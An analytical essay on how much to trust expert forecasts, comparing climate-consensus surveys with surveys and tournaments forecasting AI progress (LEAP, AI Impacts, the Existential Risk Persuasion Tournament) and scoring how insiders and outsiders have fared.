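Surveys of Earth scientists on global warming give a very different picture. Peter Doran has worked on two of them. In the first, published in 2009, 3,146 of the 10,257 scientists invited said whether they thought human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing average global temperatures.

| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Climate scientists who published mostly on climate change | 97% (75 of 77) |
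| All the Earth scientists | 82% |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| American public, from a 2008 poll | 58% |
| Economic geologists | 47% (48 of 103) |

Agreement generally rose with specialisation, but distance from the subject doesn't explain every result in the table. Economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, know more about the Earth than most people do, yet they agreed less often than the public. Some may have had a stake in the answer, like the people at the doubtful end of MacKenzie's certainty trough. Doran found the meteorologists more interesting, pointing out that the public expects them to know about climate but most study very short-term phenomena. Their percentage is also rough, since the sample included only 36 of them.

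The near-specialists' views later moved closer to the specialists'. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, repeated the survey ten years later and found that agreement ranged from 91% among meteorologists to 100%, generally rising with expertise. Of 153 independently confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said the warming was mostly due to human activity, and everyone who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years agreed. In 2009, the 77 specialists were a better guide to the right answer than the average of all 3,146 scientists.

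A poll of specialists can't show that the specialists are right. People who doubt a field's main claim may be less likely to join it, in climate science as in AI. But the case for human-caused warming rests on measurements and physics that people outside the field can check, and agreement among scientists in neighbouring fields grew as that evidence accumulated.

### Regularity and feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why closeness helped so much with climate and so little with the forecasts. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had made his name by documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied experienced professionals whose intuitions often served them well. They conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has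 had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

The first condition requires a stable relationship between the cues a person can see and what happens next. Jason Collins, in *19 Expertise*, gives chess and poker as examples of environments that meet it. Poker involves a lot of luck but is still regular enough for people to develop skill. The stock market doesn't meet the condition, because a share's price should already reflect any public information about it. The second condition requires long practice with quick, clear feedback.

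Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Burgman and colleagues note that forecasters' predictions carry their names and that events confirm or refute them within days. Tetlock's experts were much worse off, because each election or coup differs from the last and the outcome may take years to arrive, by which time an expert can usually find an excuse for a wrong prediction. The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study worked in a fairly regular environment, as the accuracy of their average forecast shows, but economists seldom record their guesses about experiments and so rarely find out how accurate those guesses are. The pandemic disrupted many of the regularities that the social scientists in the tournaments might have relied on.

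These conditions don't explain the climate surveys. A climate scientist gets worse feedback than a political analyst, since a prediction about warming may take decades to check. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and climate scientists didn't need intuition to decide whether people were warming the planet. By 2009 there was a large body of evidence, and the specialists were most likely to have read it and to know which objections other scientists had already answered.

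People who work with the evidence for an established finding have an advantage in judging it, but some of the decisive evidence for a forecast doesn't exist yet. The 77 climate specialists would have had much less of an advantage if Doran had asked them how much carbon dioxide the world would emit in 2050, which depends on energy prices, inventions and elections.

Even where knowledge is established, an expert's training has to fit the question. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* describes a test on the methods that brain researchers use. Self-described non-experts whose first degree was in a methods subject scored 86%, while self-described experts scored 83% if their degrees were in biology and 79% if they were in psychology.

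### Is politics a special case?

An engineer might accept Tetlock's findings but deny that they apply to technology. Voters and generals react to events and to each other, while computer chips and weeds behave more regularly. On this view, people who understand a technical system should be able to predict it better than people who don't.

There is some evidence that expertise improves judgement. Burgman and colleagues cite research in which judgements improved with experience in physics and weather forecasting, and in which experts estimated facts in their own area better than lay people did. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and those who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper were better calibrated than those who had published none.

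On the other hand, the same 76 people performed about equally well regardless of whether they had given expert advice on the reef before, whether they worked for a government or a university, and whether they were a doctor or professor. Burgman's life scientists also answered factual questions in technical fields, and their standing still predicted little about their accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters predicted the results of a controlled experiment, a very different task from predicting a coup.

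Most of the evidence that expertise helps comes from comparing people who have some expertise with people who have little or none, while most of the evidence that it doesn't comes from comparing people who already have a fair amount. Both results would make sense if knowledge of a subject improved judgement up to a modest level and added little after that, which is also how CXO Advisory's notes describe Tetlock's experts. If AI is similar, it matters a good deal whether an economist has followed AI research at all, and much less whether she is a professor. This is a guess from other fields, and scores from forecasting tournaments on AI questions are a more direct test.

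### Which kind of question is AI?

There is already evidence about what AI systems can do now, just as there is about the cause of global warming, so it makes sense to listen more to people who have tested the systems or read the tests closely. But being slow to accept the evidence is a bigger problem with AI, because the systems change quickly. The climate scientists' view was still true when meteorologists came round to it by 2019, whereas a biologist who takes two extra years to accept the evidence about a language model will be right about a system that is already obsolete.

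Estimating when AI will reach a milestone is mostly forecasting. Some parts of the forecast are fairly regular, such as how much test scores rise when developers spend more on training. Other parts, such as funding and regulation, are more like the questions Tetlock studied. People close to the research should be better at predicting the regular parts, especially if they check their predictions against the results.

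The neuroscientist's friends may get that kind of practice every week. A researcher who predicts which of two training methods will need fewer examples can run both and often know within days, so after several years her intuition about such comparisons may be very good. But unless she started unusually early, she has never made a ten-year forecast about learning from few examples and seen how it turned out. She may feel equally sure of both judgements, and the neuroscientist can't easily tell which one rests on practice. The neuroscientist could ask her how many predictions of each kind she has made and how many she has been able to check.

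## What each group of experts expects of AI

When researchers have put the same questions about AI to several fields, they have found much more disagreement within fields than between them. A listener therefore can't reliably correct for an expert's field by adjusting an economist's forecast up and an engineer's down, even though many people assume that economists are sceptical about AI and that the people who build it are optimistic. The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades.

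### Four groups on one panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The Institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

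The Institute wanted experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so it invited highly cited AI authors, contributors to leading models, prominent economists, economists who study AI, and research staff at think tanks. Many of the panel's economists had therefore already taken an interest in AI, and they may not think like economists in general. Biologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians don't have a group of their own.

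Each survey has five or six questions, such as what share of US work hours generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) will assist in 2030. For each question, a panelist gives a median forecast and the values that she thinks the true figure has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. She sees past figures and the rules for settling the question, and explains her reasoning in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

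The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median was 10%. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more. Across all questions of this kind, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### 32 comparisons out of 408

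Very little of this disagreement is between fields. The Institute compared every pair of the four groups on each forecast where it was clear which answer meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If the groups had held identical views, about 20 would have done so by chance.

The Institute considers 7.8% similar to what chance would produce, which is slightly generous. Chance alone would produce 32 or more significant results only about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the same people answered many of the questions and each group appears in three of the six pairs, so a few unusually pessimistic economists could produce several significant results at once.

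The groups are also small enough for a test to miss real differences. With 70 people in each of two groups, the gap between their averages must be nearly half a standard deviation for a test to detect it 80% of the time. Judging by the spread of answers, that is about 7 percentage points on the question about work hours. If economists' forecasts were 4 points lower than computer scientists' on average, the test would detect the gap only about a third of the time. Fewer people answered each survey than joined the panel, so the true chance is even lower.

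The 408 comparisons are more informative together than individually. If every pair of groups differed by a quarter of a standard deviation on every question, at least a quarter of the comparisons should have been significant. Gaps of about a tenth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce the 7.8% that were, as would larger gaps on a few questions. LEAP is therefore good evidence against a large, general divide between these four groups, but much weaker evidence that economists and computer scientists agree on any particular question.

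The panel's design may also make the groups' answers more similar. Everyone who answered the question about work hours saw the same starting figure of 2%, which came from an early version of a paper whose later estimates centre on 4.1%. An economist and an engineer who both start from 2% will probably give closer answers than they would in separate newspaper interviews.

### Who agreed to join

People from industry were the least likely to take part. Of the 1,640 on the Institute's full list, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey. The rate was about 8.5% for computer scientists and for economists, and 11% for policy specialists.

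Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people in the Institute's original target group but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds work on risks from AI, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people. That brought laboratory staff up to 16% and people with ties to effective altruism down to 12%, and the main results barely changed.

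This is only partly reassuring. If the laboratory staff who expect the fastest progress were too busy to join, doubling the weight of their colleagues' answers would not recover the missing views. Also, the tests for differences between groups used the unweighted answers.

Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Those 20 are about 6% of all the experts, though some of the others worked for smaller model developers. If the 20 differed from the rest of the panel by half a standard deviation, a statistical test would miss the difference about four times in ten. The finding that industry staff and economists expect similar things is therefore weak evidence of what the people closest to the most capable models expect. The heads of the leading laboratories do seem to differ from the panel. They have predicted human-level or superhuman AI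 by dates between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected it later.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about the economy

Economists and AI specialists could expect similar progress in AI and still disagree about its effects on the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions by asking academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about both.

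The survey gave respondents three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true.

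The median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Economists, who are reputed to be sceptical, gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4% on average. The median forecast for annual US GDP growth was 2.5% in every group, modestly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%.

Forecasts varied more when respondents had to assume the rapid scenario. Economists' median forecast was then 3.5% growth, with the share of adults in work or looking for it falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Growth forecasts across the expert groups were around 4%. Karger and colleagues found that the gaps between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. Disagreement is more typical between an economist who expects AI to transform the economy and one who expects a modest boost than between an economist and an engineer.

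A forecaster's overall growth figure depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is and how much growth she expects in it. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Anna gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, so her overall forecast is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2%. Ben also expects 3% growth if progress is rapid but gives it a 40% chance, so his forecast is 2.4%. Carla gives it a 20% chance, as Anna does, but expects 8% growth if it happens, so her forecast is 3.2%. Anna's forecast is much further from Carla's than from Ben's, even though she and Carla agree on how likely rapid AI progress is.

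In the real data, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was of Carla's kind. This contradicts the view, which Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham (2025), that economic forecasters disagree mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. An economist who predicts modest growth may therefore still expect very capable AI, but think that regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity will limit its effects.

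Economists and the public differed more clearly over policy. About 72% of economists supported retraining workers, a targeted measure, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, which are broader. The public supported both kinds of measure.

The agreement on capabilities does not independently confirm LEAP's result. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run both projects, and Ezra Karger and several colleagues worked on both. The projects also recruited from similar circles, and a different team might choose different economists.

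### Tasks or occupations?

The AI Impacts surveys cover one broad group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in journals, but they show how much the wording of a question matters. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 survey, and both went to researchers who had recently published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly the same questions but expanded the list of venues from two to six.

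Each survey asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and gave others the question about every *occupation*. AI Impacts also varied how it asked about timing, asking some people for the year by which the event would have a given probability and others for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years.

In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates.

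The gap also appeared in AI Impacts' latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, the forecast dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are so far apart. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list of invitees.

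A reader who sees only the 2042 date will be misled about what these researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents. That seems better than choosing one wording, though the combined date would still depend on how many people answered each question.

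### Wording against discipline

In the 2023 survey, a change in the question's wording moved the forecast by 69 years, from 24 years after the survey to 93. No difference between fields in LEAP or in Karger and colleagues' study is nearly as large.

The comparison is rough, because no survey has varied both the wording and the discipline on the same question. Many of LEAP's questions also stop at 2030 or 2040, too soon to reveal a disagreement about the end of the century. The two wordings produce much closer forecasts at short range. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. Wording should therefore matter less when economists and computer scientists are both forecasting the next few years.

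LEAP's own forecast of AGI shows how easily definitions can mislead someone who compares dates. In spring 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That looks only eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042. But the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a year on the assumption that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

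LEAP's AGI has to outperform very good professionals, but only at non-physical work, and it can cost up to five times as much as they do. AI Impacts' machines have to do everything, including physical work, more cheaply than human workers. So the conference authors gave the earlier date for what looks like the harder achievement. They may be more optimistic than LEAP's experts, or they may have thought less about physical work than the question required, and comparing the two dates can't show which.

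### Four groups in 2012

An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found fairly small differences between groups that had very different reasons to care about AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year |
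|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |

People who had attended a conference on AGI unsurprisingly expected human-level AI soonest, and they were also the most willing to answer. They made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the replies, and their median of 2040 was also the median for the whole sample. A headline that "experts" expected human-level AI by 2040 would have given the view of the most enthusiastic group. The most-cited authors, who are probably the experts most readers would have in mind, had a median of 2050. Even so, the largest gap between groups was ten years.

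### Changes of mind

In the four AI Impacts surveys, the average forecast for when AI will be able to do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey.) Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the shift to 2047 reflects real progress or an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future. The habit can't explain the whole series, because the 2016 forecast was 45 years away, but it could explain the two most recent forecasts, which were 24 and 18 years away. Different people answered each survey, so the average could have changed without anyone changing their mind.

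In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its members to forecast how important AI will be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, while the public fell further behind both groups.

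Individual panelists changed their answers more than these averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much, so most of the large changes cancelled out. Some of those people had presumably learned something, but others may have just answered a vague question differently nine months later, so one person's change of mind is hard to interpret.

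Superforecasters were at first more cautious than the experts. In LEAP's first three surveys, they expected less progress than the experts on 26% of forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on the rest. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median forecast for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

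All three dates imply that progress will slow, or at least that forecasters doubted the trend. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. At METR's slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that is about 17 months, or autumn 2027. Before the survey closed, METR had added a model that could complete tasks of just over three hours.

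## How insiders' and outsiders' AI forecasts have scored

People who doubt that AI will keep up its recent pace have mostly been wrong about benchmark scores. In the forecasts researchers have checked, AI specialists usually underestimated these scores, and superforecasters underestimated them by more. The record outside benchmarks is more mixed, and in one experiment economists and machine-learning experts both expected far too much of AI. The evidence is also thinner than the number of forecasting questions suggests, because a few causes explain most of the surprises.

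### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. Over four months they made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

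By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
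| Score reached on MMLU (exam across 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single figure of 21% is not a bad miss. If it is the probability the group gave to a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, averaging 50%. On these four questions, the domain experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated the result on all four, and each time the superforecasters gave it less than half the probability that the experts did.

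Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Whether that had happened by July 2025 has a yes-or-no answer, so the Brier score applies to the probabilities in the last row. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. These scores are similar even though the experts gave gold almost four times the probability. Someone who runs mathematics competitions might reasonably prepare for an event with a 1-in-12 chance and ignore one with a 1-in-43 chance.

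The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

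Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

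The domain experts expected more of technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. But the scores would be the same if specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and that optimism happened to turn out to be right for AI.

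### AI specialists and specialists in other risks

The "domain experts" in these results appear to be people who answered questions in their own field, so on the AI questions they should be AI specialists. Comparing their AI forecasts with those of the specialists in nuclear war or pandemics would be a good test of how much weight to give a more distant expert's opinion on AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI specialists generally expected AI to reach certain benchmarks somewhat sooner than other participants did. Progress on those benchmarks did turn out to be faster than the others had expected. But the others included superforecasters as well as specialists in other fields, so the comparison doesn't show whether nuclear experts, for example, did as well as AI experts or much worse. The groups were also small.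 The tournament had 80 to 90 experts across at least four kinds of risk, and probably only a few dozen of them specialised in AI.

Some of the low forecasts may have come from underestimating how fast spending on AI training would grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares participants' answers with estimates by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in the field. Epoch estimated annual growth of 34% to 91%, while superforecasters gave 6% to 11% and experts, who here include people from outside AI, gave 6% to 20%. Spending that grows 10% a year rises by a factor of 1.6 in five years, while at 60% a year it rises by a factor of more than 10. The participants' forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when the Institute summarised the results.

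Someone who understands neural networks can still make this sort of mistake, and an outsider can avoid it without learning much about them. An economist is probably better able than most programmers to find out how fast an industry's investment is growing.

### Earlier contests and surveys

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had found a similar pattern before the tournament. In 2021 he organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following years. They expected the best system to score about 57% on MMLU in 2022, and it scored about 68%. The forecasters also gave probability distributions, and the results on MMLU and MATH were both far out in the tails. The forecasts did somewhat better on two tests of image and video recognition.

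Sarma and colleagues note that over the contest's first two years, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse in the first year than the contest's forecasters, but he had no predictions recorded in advance to check this against.

Other early checks did not find that forecasters were too cautious. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those predictions after ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of where results fell within forecasters' predicted distributions in an AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Results clustered near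 the top would have suggested that forecasters expected too little progress, but the results were spread evenly enough that chance could explain any unevenness.

Both findings are compatible with Steinhardt's. The 32 milestones include robots and games as well as language, so underestimates of progress in LLMs can cancel out overestimates of progress elsewhere. Failing to find a bias across a mixed set of questions also doesn't rule out a moderate one. For questions about language models, the contest seems more relevant than the pooled results.

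### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters in 2025 had seen ChatGPT and its successors, so they could have corrected their earlier caution. Three sources report how they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the actual results for that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a November and December 2025 survey of its LEAP panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores several groups' forecasts over 18 months, partly using questions from LEAP, where he is a panelist.

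| Forecast of | Who | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), 2025 | Survey respondents | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer use), 2025 | Survey respondents | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems), 2026 | LEAP's median expert | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
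| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks AI assists with, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

All six results were higher than the forecasts or arrived early. The respondents to Epoch AI's survey were about right on two other benchmarks, one of them in research-level mathematics, so underestimation was common but not universal. Epoch AI also calls the respondents' OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but it corrected the result after writing the post. The forecast missed the original figure of 66.3% by about 6 points and the corrected figure by almost 13.

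The coding result is less impressive than it looks because it rests on 15 problems. According to a comment under the Institute's post, the top four models had solved one problem each at the time of the survey, so a forecast of 14% meant about two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, as many as the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

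But the same commenter points out that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The question also resolves to the best score, and the problems change from quarter to quarter. One unusually easy set would be enough to push the answer above the forecast, and no later score could lower it. Some panelists may have judged the models correctly but forecast too low because they overlooked this rule.

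The forecast for work tasks may have been too low because LEAP's panelists started from the wrong figure, even though they overestimated growth. They had seen the early starting figure of 2%, not the corrected 4.1%. If most of them expected 4% by the end of 2025, they expected AI's share of work to double in about a year. From the corrected figure, it rose by about 40%, to 5.7%.

The revenue result is harder to explain away, because superforecasters should, if anything, be better at forecasting company revenue than benchmarks, since revenue depends on customers and competition as well as on technology. They expected less revenue for December than Anthropic and OpenAI had reached by July. Todd's figure of $100 billion fits two press reports from August 2026, Reuters's "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" and The Business Times's "ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate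 tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO".

These results don't show whether LEAP's computer scientists did better than its economists. When the Institute reported the coding result, it was still looking forward to identifying the panel's most accurate forecasters.

### Todd's ranking

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over those 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks that reading a company head's "within six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked pretty well.

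The ranking closely matches how near each group is to the work, but it also matches how optimistic each group was. When AI improves quickly, the groups that expected the most will look the best, whether they had better information or were just more hopeful. A period in which AI disappointed people would have helped separate these explanations, but Todd's 18 months didn't include one. He also made his rule for company heads with hindsight, and it is loose, since the far end of its range is three times as far away as the near end.

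Todd has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But he also scores himself. The outcome fell within his range for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

His explanation of these misses is useful to anyone who forecasts benchmarks. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also didn't fully appreciate that low scores tend to grow by multiplication. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who adds two points for each further period will expect 10% after three of them, while one who doubles the score each time will expect 32%. (Doubling can't go on for long after that,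 because the score can't exceed 100%.)

The more aggressive forecasts were sometimes too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, according to Todd.

The results depend on which forecasts are selected. *2025 in AI predictions* collects notable public predictions about AI, and those about 2025 were mostly too optimistic. People are more likely to notice and record bold predictions than dull ones, so such a collection will overstate how optimistic forecasters were. Todd's scores draw heavily on the median answers of panels and so understate it, because a median doesn't show the views of people who expected AGI by the end of the year, whom newspapers often quote.

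### When AI did worse than the experts expected

The clearest error in the other direction comes from a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task, and compared how long tasks took with and without them. It also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result.

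For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists' forecast implied a time of 61 minutes with AI, the machine-learning experts' forecast 62, and the programmers' own forecast 76. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, which would make it 119 minutes. Even after finishing the work, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

Economists and machine-learning experts were wrong by almost the same amount, so knowing how the systems work didn't help here. The programmers came closest, perhaps because they knew the projects, but they too got the direction wrong. Coding benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time, and someone who knew them well could easily have expected a large speed-up. Predicting the trial's result also required knowing how much time skilled programmers lose reading and correcting an AI tool's code.

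METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, estimated a speed-up instead, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the follow-up may have understated the benefit. The experts' forecasts may prove to have been a year or two early, which would still be a serious error for a manager who had planned her staffing around them. The original trial may be good evidence that experts can be confidently wrong, but it included only sixteen programmers, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

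### Should anyone defer to superforecasters?

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance. People have since argued a lot about which group to trust more.

People who favour superforecasters point to their accuracy on many short-term political and economic questions, and say they may be less prone to the groupthink of a single field. They also argue that AI specialists are experts in software, but whether AI could kill everyone also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, which people don't learn from training language models.

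Critics reply that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Some say most participants in the tournament knew little about AI and took the progress of 2022 for hype. The benchmark questions partly support the critics, since superforecasters gave an average probability of less than 10% to the four results.

A defender of the superforecasters can answer that benchmarks don't measure real-world effects. An AI system can win gold at a mathematics competition without changing how most people work, and METR's trial shows how far benchmark results can be from ordinary usefulness. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This is a good defence of forecasts about extinction, because a forecaster could be wrong about every benchmark and still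 be right about how hard it is to kill eight billion people. It works less well as a general defence, because superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue, which is a real-world effect.

The Institute ranked the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and checked whether the more accurate ones gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so these scores don't justify dismissing either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

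The choice of skilled forecasters also matters. A commenter under the Institute's summary pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The two events differ, and only 13 people made Samotsvety's forecast. Another commenter suggested in reply that the tournament had the advantages of incentives and a larger sample, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology.

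The superforecasters' answers were sometimes inconsistent with each other too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had built a model that uses hardware prices, spending on training and improvements in algorithms to predict when AI will transform the economy. When the Institute put the superforecasters' own forecasts of these quantities into her model, the chance of such a transformation by 2070 was about 35%. When the Institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but a reader who defers to them still has to choose between two numbers that differ by a factor of about nine.

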